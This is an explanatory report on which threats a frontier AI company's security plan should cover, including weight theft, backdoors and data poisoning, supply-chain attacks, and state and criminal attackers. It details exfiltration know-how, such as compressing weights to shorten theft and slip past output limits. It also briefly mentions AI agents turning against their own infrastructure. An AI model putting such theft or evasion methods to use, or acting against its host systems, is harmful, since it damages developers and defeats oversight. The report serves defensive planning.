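# Which threats should a frontier AI company's security plan cover?

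## What does a frontier AI company need to protect, and from whom?

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, develops models that are among the most capable at the time. It spends heavily to train a model and earns the money back by selling access to it. It holds several things that other people want: the trained model, the methods that produced it, records of what its users typed, and data centres full of specialised chips. Some attackers want to copy these things, while others want to damage them or alter them without anyone noticing.

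Public discussion has often centred on hostile governments, whose intelligence services are the hardest attackers to stop. A company also has to consider criminals, its own staff, its paying customers, and the AI systems it runs inside its own network. It has to list what it owns and who might attack it before it can decide how much to spend on defending against each threat.

### The parts of a threat model

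A threat model is a written statement of what the company wants to protect, from whom, against which methods, and what happens if protection fails. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes one variety, which focuses on selected data, as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence. Souppaya and Scarfone drafted it for NIST, the US government's standards institute, so that organisations would not have to rely solely on general "best practice" lists.

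A usable threat model has five parts. The asset is what is worth protecting, and the adversary is whoever wants to take or harm it. Capability is the money, people, skill and existing access the adversary can use. The route, which specialists call an attack vector, is the adversary's path to the asset. The consequence is the harm if the attack works. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) uses slightly different terms and adds the adversary's intent and targeting. Targeting is how far the adversary has singled out this organisation. In the guide, risk typically depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

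Quillmere, a fictional company, has just finished training its best model. The asset is the file of model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The adversary is a group of ten experienced criminal hackers who hope to sell the file or demand a ransom for it. Their capability is several months of work and a million dollars, and they start with no access to Quillmere. Their route is to trick an engineer into giving up a password, use the account to reach systems the engineer never needed, and find a second copy of the weights that a research team left on a poorly guarded server. The consequence is that strangers can run Quillmere's model without its safeguards, and Quillmere cannot take the file back.

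Most of the entry would change if the attacker were a disgruntled engineer instead of the gang. The engineer would have almost no budget but would already have a password, so the first step of the route would disappear. Quillmere therefore needs many such entries, including a few with no attacker. NIST gives the example of a server going offline, which could result from hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

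### What the company holds

Model weights come first on most lists. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose study of weight security supplied much of the field's vocabulary, focused on them partly because they hold the results of a company's spending on chips, data and research in one file. A rival would need all three to reproduce a model, and RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Because the file runs to terabytes and few tasks require anyone to read all of it, a company can help protect the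 weights by keeping them on a small number of closely watched servers.

It is hard to establish how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier cited press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral as evidence of one, and possibly two, irreversible leaks of models that then ranked among the best. The two statements are consistent only if leaks are not counted as thefts, though a leak also puts the weights out of the company's control. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

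A frontier AI company also needs to protect its algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data at scale. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it or can sell it to someone who does. Insights are also much harder to protect than weights because some fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study's expert workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's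 attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Source code overlaps with insights, because much of a company's know-how exists as code. An attacker who can edit the code as well as read it can also change what the company builds, by altering the training software, or who can reach it, by altering the access-control software. RAND's examples of severe breaches at companies that had invested heavily in security include Google, where intruders could alter source code, and Microsoft, where the hacking group Lapsus$ stole some.

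A rival can assemble much of the same training data, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers. The parts that a company paid experts to write are still worth stealing. For the rest, data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in the data, is a greater danger than theft.

A frontier AI company also needs to protect user data, because a leak would harm users first, whether or not the model is affected. People type medical worries, unreleased software and legal drafts into chatbots. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI systems, includes user inputs and model outputs among the things a developer must keep private, along with weights and training data.

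A frontier AI company needs to protect its computing capacity because its other assets are of little use without it. An attacker may want to use the company's chips without permission or stop them from running. Thiergart warned that covert sabotage could make a project underperform and waste resources for a long time before anyone detects it.

The last item is the integrity of the model itself, meaning that it behaves as its developer trained it to and nobody has tampered with it. Integrity is one of three properties that security specialists have long worked to protect, along with confidentiality and availability. In NIST's definitions, which come from US law, confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits, and a theft of weights breaches it. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and an attacker breaches it by planting a backdoor,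 a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. Availability means timely and reliable access, and an attacker breaches it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it can no longer serve anyone.

*AI Integrity* argues that industry and government both give integrity too little attention, and that it may be harder to defend in AI than in ordinary software. Frontier models learn their behaviour from enormous datasets. Nobody writes that behaviour line by line, so a reviewer can't fix it by finding and deleting a bad line. Thiergart added that a rival whose models are just as good has less reason to steal, but if both sides are using AI to speed up their own AI research, each gains a great deal from slowing the other down. A company protected only against theft would still be exposed to that rival's best move, which is to slow the company's research.

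### Five grades of attacker, five grades of defence

Capability is the hardest part of a threat model to state precisely. RAND proposed a common scale for it. Operational capacity (OC) grades an attacking operation by its people, time, money and prior access. Security level (SL) grades a system by the operations it can withstand, using matching numbers, so an SL3 system can withstand an OC3 operation.

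| Grade | Attacker (OC) | Defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | The system can probably stop amateurs. |
| 2 | One capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | The system can probably stop most opportunistic professional attacks. |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider exploits access that the job already provides. | The system can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
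| 4 | About 100 specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover behind them. | The system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | One could plausibly claim that the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

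The last row is worded more cautiously because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few advanced ones starting on SL4 and some well below. This was a personal estimate, because companies did not publish their levels. If it was right, insiders are a particular concern, because RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes them and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only that level.

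A company can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a scale for insights that parallels the one for weights. They give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The scale does not measure attackers' intent or how many attempts they make. RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the combined chance is higher when many operations are likely. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty attempts with a 2 per cent chance each therefore have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. This means that many weak attackers can be a greater danger than one strong attacker who may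 never attack.

RAND also limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and set aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access to a model. It covers copying through paid access only partly. RAND lists distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, among its attack vectors, and its SL3 measures limit how many queries one set of credentials can make. But RAND's scale measures the resources used to break in, so it does not show how much a customer with a valid account and a modest budget can learn. It also does not grade harm that the AI itself does. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists among current risks AI agents (systems that act through tools and computers with little human direction) that turn against the infrastructure they run on.

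### Why early writing centred on states

The emphasis on governments came from concern about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can do. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) warned that a careless developer of such AI could cause human extinction. The worst outcome of a hack would therefore be that incautious people obtain the technology, or that fear of theft makes everyone rush to develop it. States seemed most likely to attempt such a hack because they already treated AI as a source of military advantage, had a record of industrial espionage, and had access to public arguments for the strategic importance of advanced AI.

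The authors, one on Anthropic's security team and the other a researcher in AI governance, also thought that defending a modern AI project against ordinary cybercriminals was "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult", while defending it against a state was extremely difficult. On that view, extra effort should go where ordinary good practice is not enough. This is a sound way to direct scarce attention, but their own cases suggest that less capable attackers also deserve some of it. Of the three recent breaches they describe, one involved costly spyware sold to governments. Teenagers were probably behind the other two, the hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts in 2020 and the Lapsus$ attack on the chip designer NVIDIA.

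"Beyond state adversaries" therefore means a longer list that still includes states. Such lists are normal outside AI. NIST, for example, names insiders, competitors, suppliers, partners and customers alongside nation-states as possible adversaries. An AI company needs the longer list even though RAND's grades are cumulative, so that a company able to stop the best-resourced states from stealing its weights would, by definition, stop every lesser thief too. RAND considered that level of defence out of reach, and a company has to survive in the meantime. Reaching it also would not guarantee protection against anyone the company lets in on purpose, such as a customer or an AI agent.

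Attackers also change their timing, target or method when they meet a strong safeguard, usually choosing the easiest option left. NIST calls this threat shifting. States do it as readily as criminals. A government that cannot get into the servers holding the model weights can still bribe an employee, break into a supplier, or open a customer account under a false name.

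## What can a hostile government do that other attackers cannot?

Criminal gangs and intelligence services can both trick an engineer into giving up a password, but they differ more in what they can do when easy methods fail. A government controls borders and telephone networks. It can wait years for a result, does not need the operation to make money, and can shield its own hackers from arrest. In a 2024 study of the theft of model weights, RAND estimated how much such advantages matter for each method of attack.

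### The routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Fifteen are ordinary hacking, in which attackers exploit software flaws to run their own code, steal or guess passwords, break the system that controls access, or avoid that system by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Another five are specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in software that machine-learning teams share. Three involve reaching data or networks closed to outsiders, for instance by tapping a cable. Seven are physical and range from leaving an infected USB stick in the car park to a military takeover of the building. Three go through suppliers. The last five target people and include bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

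RAND then worked with experts to score how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed with each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with common protections. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The scores below cover criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), standard state operations (OC4) and the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

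| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the whole organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Drawing on many unknown software flaws | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tampering with code the company builds on | 4 | 5 | 5 |
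| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first five rows show the vectors that most distinguish states from other attackers. The last four show that spies aren't the only ones who use bribery or tamper with suppliers. Across the full list, RAND gave the top score to two vectors at OC3, nine at OC4 and twenty at OC5. Nine vectors score 1 for all attackers up to OC3 but score higher for states, though RAND counts eight in its text.

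These numbers are rough estimates that combine the opinions of several experts. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about states or about physical, human and supply-chain attacks, so the steepest rises in the table are among the least certain scores. RAND thought those scores might well be too low, because the most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years.

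### What a state adds

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Single zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a gang can afford some of them, but a state can collect them in bulk. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the vendor, and the US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use. RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it too, so the flaws can stay usable for years.

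Defenders need more layers of security against attackers who have more zero-days. Monitoring software and a second barrier may stop an intruder with two zero-days, but one with fifty can break the monitoring software as well. RAND's benchmarks therefore call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Patience matters most for attacks through people. A state can wait while a planted applicant gets hired, earns trust and moves to the team that handles the weights, and it can plant several applicants. A gang with only a few months cannot easily wait that long. A state can also pressure anyone within its reach, such as an employee who has relatives in the country or has to cross its border. RAND points to press reports that someone copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during an official trip to China in 2007. Capable attackers, including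 states, may also keep people ready to get at devices that travellers leave in hotel rooms.

Some physical attacks are cheap. Attackers dressed as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's London office, and a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a machine costs $180. A state has an advantage when the target has guards, cameras and electronic locks, because the state can attack the security equipment first. States also began developing eavesdropping technology long before other attackers. By 1947, the Soviet Union was using laser microphones to pick up conversations up to 1,600 feet away, and a modern state can tap the cables that carry internet traffic.

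Governments can also go further than criminals in attacking supply chains. Criminals can slip malicious code into an open-source package, but the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the machines it sold. RAND gave deliberate backdoors of this kind in access-control products a score of only 2 even at OC5, so the method is powerful but rare.

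The price of an attack is therefore a poor guide to whether a state will attempt it. A state that already owns a $500,000 exploit pays only the small extra cost of using it again, so a security team can't rule out a break-in just because it needs an exploit that expensive. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it expects only a handful of operations at OC5.

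### Getting a large file out

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them out of the company's servers. Suppose Quillmere, the fictional company from the previous section, has a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 1,000 gigabytes. If Quillmere's servers can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer takes at least 100 days, or 25 if the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size.

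A longer transfer gives Quillmere more chances to notice it. If Quillmere has a 1 per cent chance of catching the transfer on any given day, the thief has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of finishing a 100-day transfer undetected, and about 78 per cent for a 25-day transfer. Both figures overstate the thief's chances, because real customers would use part of the daily allowance and so slow the transfer.

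Companies already compress models so that they run more cheaply, but they stop when the model becomes slow or awkward to use. A thief can compress the model further and repair it later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model of 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold, retrained it briefly, and found that it lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard test of knowledge. They estimated that compression on this scale could cut the time to steal a large model from months to days. Their model started at two bytes per parameter. Quillmere's uses one, so the same compression would shrink its file eightfold and the transfer would take 12 or 13 days.

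It is less clear that this works on a frontier model. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 7 billion parameters about tenfold, its score on the same test fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that larger models may tolerate being compressed a hundredfold or more, but they base this on how closely the restored numbers match the originals and did not fully test whether the restored model still worked. Quillmere should not count on having 100 days, but it has no firm evidence that it has only one or two.

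A company that sells only text can set a tight outbound limit, but one that sells images, speech or video must allow far more traffic, which makes theft easier to hide. Brown and colleagues propose physically separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send finished media to users. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it.

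Brown and colleagues tested three further defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by a modest 3 to 10 per cent.
- They regularly rearranged the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. An attacker who knew about the trick could undo much of it, though rebuilding a whole model this way looked much harder than rebuilding one layer.
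- They hid a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy originated. The mark was cheap to add and survived ordinary retraining, and they judged it the most promising of the three. They did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

A hidden mark helps a model's owner prove where a suspicious model came from. It works better against a criminal who sells copies or a rival company the owner can take to court than against a government, which can run the stolen model on its own closed network, where the owner can't inspect it.

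None of these measures stops someone from walking out with a storage drive, a case the study did not cover. A state has more ways than a gang to get someone into the room where the drives are kept.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Limits on outbound data are almost useless for protecting algorithmic insights. A thousand-word note explaining a new training method takes up about 6 kilobytes. At the average rate allowed by Quillmere's limit of 10 gigabytes a day, sending it would take about a twentieth of a second. A thief could also memorize the method and avoid using the network.

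In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to such insights. They kept the nine categories and the five grades of attacker, listed 44 attack vectors, and proposed five levels of defence, building on the levels for protecting model weights. Six of the vectors are new, including reading over someone's shoulder, watching a site from outside, and drawing secrets out of staff in conversation. The list also includes former employees, who leave with knowledge the company cannot take back, and data poisoning, which here means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks its developer's methods.

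A company can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, but its researchers need the ideas to do their work. The same insight can be in code on a laptop, a design document, a slide for executives and the memories of the people who worked on it, and each of these needs different protection. Competitors can also infer some insights from how a product behaves. The experts in the study rated several attack vectors, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, as feasible for even the weakest grade of attacker, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

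Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only what its work needs. At level 2, the company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, largely as an informal habit. At level 3, it sets up formal compartments with access lists. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company should be able to steal from only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe detecting the spy as difficult and do not claim that the company would succeed.

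Level 4 would change daily life at a research company. Staff working on the most sensitive insights would need a second person present to open them. They would leave their phones outside and work without wireless internet in rooms that block sound and radio signals. They would be screened on the way out, report certain relationships, and submit social media posts for review. The company would restrict foreign travel, require people to take holidays so that a colleague might notice something odd in their absence, and allow remote work only from approved fixed locations. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run remotely.

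At level 5, remote work on the protected insights ends. The most sensitive work moves to isolated, shielded buildings, perhaps with living quarters on site, and only people with a government-style clearance can enter. Nobody may belong to two of the top compartments, which is especially awkward for AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. Each compartment also buys its equipment through a separate channel, in case a state has tampered with one of the channels.

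### Theft and sabotage

RAND's scores concern theft. A government that wants to slow a rival down could also damage the rival's work, which may require less access than stealing it.

A thief has to read the whole model file and get it out. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so a thief caught on day 60 of a 100-day transfer may get little of value. A saboteur may need to make only one change and doesn't have to take anything out. A saboteur can also poison public web pages that a company later uses for training, without ever entering its network. In one of RAND's examples, attackers slipped a malicious package into a preview version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and extracted data from the systems that installed it. An attacker in the same position could have tried to corrupt training instead.

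Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows how much effort a state will put into an attack. It used at least four zero-days. According to a 2019 press report, a mechanic allegedly carried it in on a USB device and plugged the device into the control systems or an engineer's machine. The attackers could do the damage without taking anything back out.

Covert sabotage might take as much spying as stealing a model. To make a model slightly worse at reasoning without causing it to fail the company's tests, an attacker would have to understand both the training process and the tests. Crude sabotage, such as wrecking a server, is easier, but the company would soon notice and could restore the server from a backup. The covert kind that Thiergart warned about therefore suits an attacker with time and expertise. A state may prefer it to theft if it lacks the chips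 to run a stolen model, or if it wants to use the threat of sabotage to deter a rival government.

A plan built around theft would leave gaps, because outbound limits and hidden marks don't stop malicious changes. Other measures on RAND's list help against both theft and malicious changes, such as requiring several people to approve sensitive actions and frequently comparing systems with a known clean copy. Quillmere would also have to extend those checks to its training data and code.

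### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known, publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. In September 2026, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, had accused China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so the companies would not have needed access to the weights.

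The warning suggests that copying models through ordinary access is a current problem. It provides little evidence about whether anyone has also broken in and stolen one, since a theft by a state can stay hidden for years. In one case RAND describes, Chinese hackers acquired an American hacking tool and used it for at least four years before outsiders discovered it.

### Whether a company can keep a state out

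RAND's experts disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Much of the remaining work looks like engineering, which is a reason for optimism. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach with the off-the-shelf products and standard practice of 2024, but the measures in its benchmark would need further development, not new science. Copies of the weights that are not serving customers would be kept on a network with no outside connection, under rules that stop even authorised staff from taking out large amounts of data. For copies in use, RAND recommends developing special hardware that allows only a narrow set of operations. Experts also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data protected even while working on it, is valuable. In mid-2024, RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

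The pessimists can point to the record of organisations that already take such precautions. RAND's examples of severe breaches include breaches of several US intelligence agencies. One expert said that classified networks meant to be isolated from the internet made unintended contact with it about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software built over 15 years to reach isolated networks through USB devices, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Isolated networks are still much harder to steal from than connected ones, but the people who run them sometimes plug in devices they shouldn't.

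Another objection is that security at this level might be possible but would slow research too much. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split over protecting insights. Specialists from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong protection would reduce productivity, but they disagreed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

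How well a company can defend against a hostile government probably depends on the asset. Weights in storage are the best candidate for very strong protection, since isolating them interferes with relatively little work. Weights that serve customers are harder to protect, and insights are hardest because guarding them means restricting researchers. SL4 is worth having even if a company can't reach SL5. It is meant to stop most operations of the kind a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, so such a state would usually have to use one of its few top-priority operations instead. SL4 helps less if the company's model is important enough to be one of those priorities.

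Shielded buildings, staff clearances and separate supply chains can take years to arrange, so a company that waits until it is sure it needs them will not have them in time. According to both RAND studies, the highest security levels may require government help.

### The company's own government

Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find protection much harder where intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A home government may not need to steal anything, because it can issue orders, restrict sales or stop buying. Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use its models for any lawful purpose and the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said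 that officials had threatened to force the change through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. The government applied the label, and Anthropic sued in March. Technical defences cannot block a lawful order, but a security team can decide in advance who receives such demands, who checks their legality, and how much access any one official or employee can grant. It also has to weigh this risk against the help it may want from the government, since relying on the government for clearances and secure buildings gives it another way to put pressure on the company.

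## What can criminals and other outside attackers do?

Attackers without government backing have to cover their own costs and can go to prison. They can still seriously harm a frontier AI company, because one poorly guarded password or supplier is enough to let them in, and they can buy what they lack from each other.

### What outside attackers want

An attacker's motive determines which assets are useful to them. A gang that wants money quickly has little use for a new training method, but a rival company might want it more than anything else on the servers.

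| Motive | Most useful assets | What the attacker can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | User data, source code, weights | Demand payment for not publishing them |
| Resale | Passwords and keys, source code, weights | Sell them to a rival, a state or another gang |
| Rivalry | Algorithmic insights, source code, weights | Improve its own models, or slow the company down |
| Protest | Internal messages, data centres, weights | Publish documents, disrupt the service or release the model |
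| Curiosity | Whatever is easiest to reach | Look around, boast, and perhaps show others the way in |

Extortion and resale often go together. TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025, hid malicious code in hundreds of free software tools and then extorted the victims. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes it as a loose collection of people from several gangs. In May 2026 the group offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest attack with its code, measured by how often people downloaded the packages each entrant had compromised. It also said it would buy any useful access the entrants obtained. A group that recruits this way can draw on far more people than it could afford to employ.

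In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, as alleged principal members of TeamPCP. Police estimated that the group's supply-chain hacking campaign had compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed over 500,000 credentials (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

Other criminals want computing power or free use of someone else's AI account. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a review of attacks for the security company VulnCheck, describes intruders who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. They used it to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

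A curious outsider may not have to break in to gain access to a company's internal models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites a US government staffer who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

### What a thief can do with stolen weights

Running a frontier model costs little per word, but the thief first needs the hardware. The model of Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. With 80-gigabyte chips, the thief would need 13 just to hold the weights, and more to serve many users. The thief also needs software that splits the work between the chips, and someone who can make it run well. Renting the chips would avoid the cost of buying them, but would put a stolen file on another company's machines and leave a payment record.

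Stealing a model makes sense only if it can do something the thief can't get more easily elsewhere. A gang that wants help with scam emails can download a free model. A thief has more reason to steal a model that its developer has not released, or has restricted because it is good at hacking. Delaney and Acharya argue that anyone hoping to reach the front of the field would have to steal unreleased models, because public ones are already months old.

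A thief can sell or publish the weights without running them. There may be few buyers, but one could be an intelligence service, which would then get the weights without mounting its own operation. Publication could do more harm than the thief could alone, because it would give the model to everyone with the chips and skill to run it.

Even without the chips to run the model, a gang that steals Quillmere's weights can demand money to delete them. If Quillmere pays, it can't check that the gang kept no copy. Quillmere should decide before an attack whether it would ever pay, and who would make that decision.

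### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two unnamed people gave this account to the New York Times, whose report ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

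OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. They decided not to tell the public or the FBI because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and, as far as they knew, was a private person who did not work for another country. The public learned of the breach from the press more than a year later.

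The hacker apparently took algorithmic insights, the hardest asset to protect, without breaking into the systems OpenAI would have guarded most closely. Nobody has shown publicly how useful the material was. Staff discussions may contain a company's best ideas, but they also contain guesses and abandoned plans.

The executives' reasoning about the hacker is questionable, because a private individual with no known government ties could still sell the stolen material to a government later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

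### How an attack through a supplier works

Attackers can reach even a well-guarded company through its suppliers, which include cloud providers, firms that handle its user or training data, and volunteers who maintain free software it installs. An attacker who compromises one popular software package can reach thousands of companies at once, including some that would have been hard to attack directly.

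In May 2026 TeamPCP did this to TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) sets out how the attack ran:

1. On 10 May the attacker made a copy of some of TanStack's code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and proposed a change that looked harmless. TanStack's automated checks ran the proposal with more permissions than an outsider should have had.
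2. Code hidden in the proposal planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that TanStack's automated jobs shared.
3. On 11 May TanStack's maintainers approved some unrelated changes, which started the normal release process. The process loaded the planted files, and the malware used the process's own permission to publish. It released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, without stealing a publishing password.
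4. When a developer installed one of these versions, the malware ran automatically. It collected keys for cloud services, code stores and other systems, and sent them to the attackers.
5. The malware also searched for other packages that the developer maintained and tried to republish them with a copy of itself inside.

Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, before TanStack's monitoring did. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

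By then the malware had reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers got into a limited set of internal code repositories that those employees could use, and took a small amount of credential material. The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Someone with a stolen certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, reached user data, altered its software or compromised its intellectual property.

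After an earlier supply-chain incident, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that block very new packages from being installed. Researchers caught the TanStack attack so quickly that even a one-day wait would have kept the malicious versions out, but the two devices had not yet received the new settings. A waiting period can also delay an urgent security fix unless someone makes an exception.

The attack also caused another AI company to distribute malware. Mistral (2026) traced its case to one developer's device, from which the malware spread into packages that Mistral publishes for its customers. The infected versions stayed online for about three hours. Some did not work because a file was missing, but one collected credentials from any Linux machine that ran it.

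TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP then advertised about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for up to $25,000. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. It said the files covered training and model delivery. Mistral replied that they were not part of its core code and that its research systems and user data were safe. Both had a reason to misstate the files' importance, but the price fits Mistral's account better because it is close to the bottom of the range that RAND gives for a single unknown software flaw.

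### Does AI put state-level attacks within criminals' reach?

The TeamPCP case shows that some attacks on AI companies never required a state attacker, as RAND's high score for criminals who tamper with suppliers' code had suggested. It is unclear whether AI also lets criminals succeed with the methods on which RAND gave them low scores.

Before the current models existed, the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* warned that AI might soon let non-state groups carry out large, sophisticated attacks. It argued that critical infrastructure had avoided the worst attacks mainly because the states capable of them had held back, and that smaller groups might not.

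In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

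Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range: 3 to 13 months). In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

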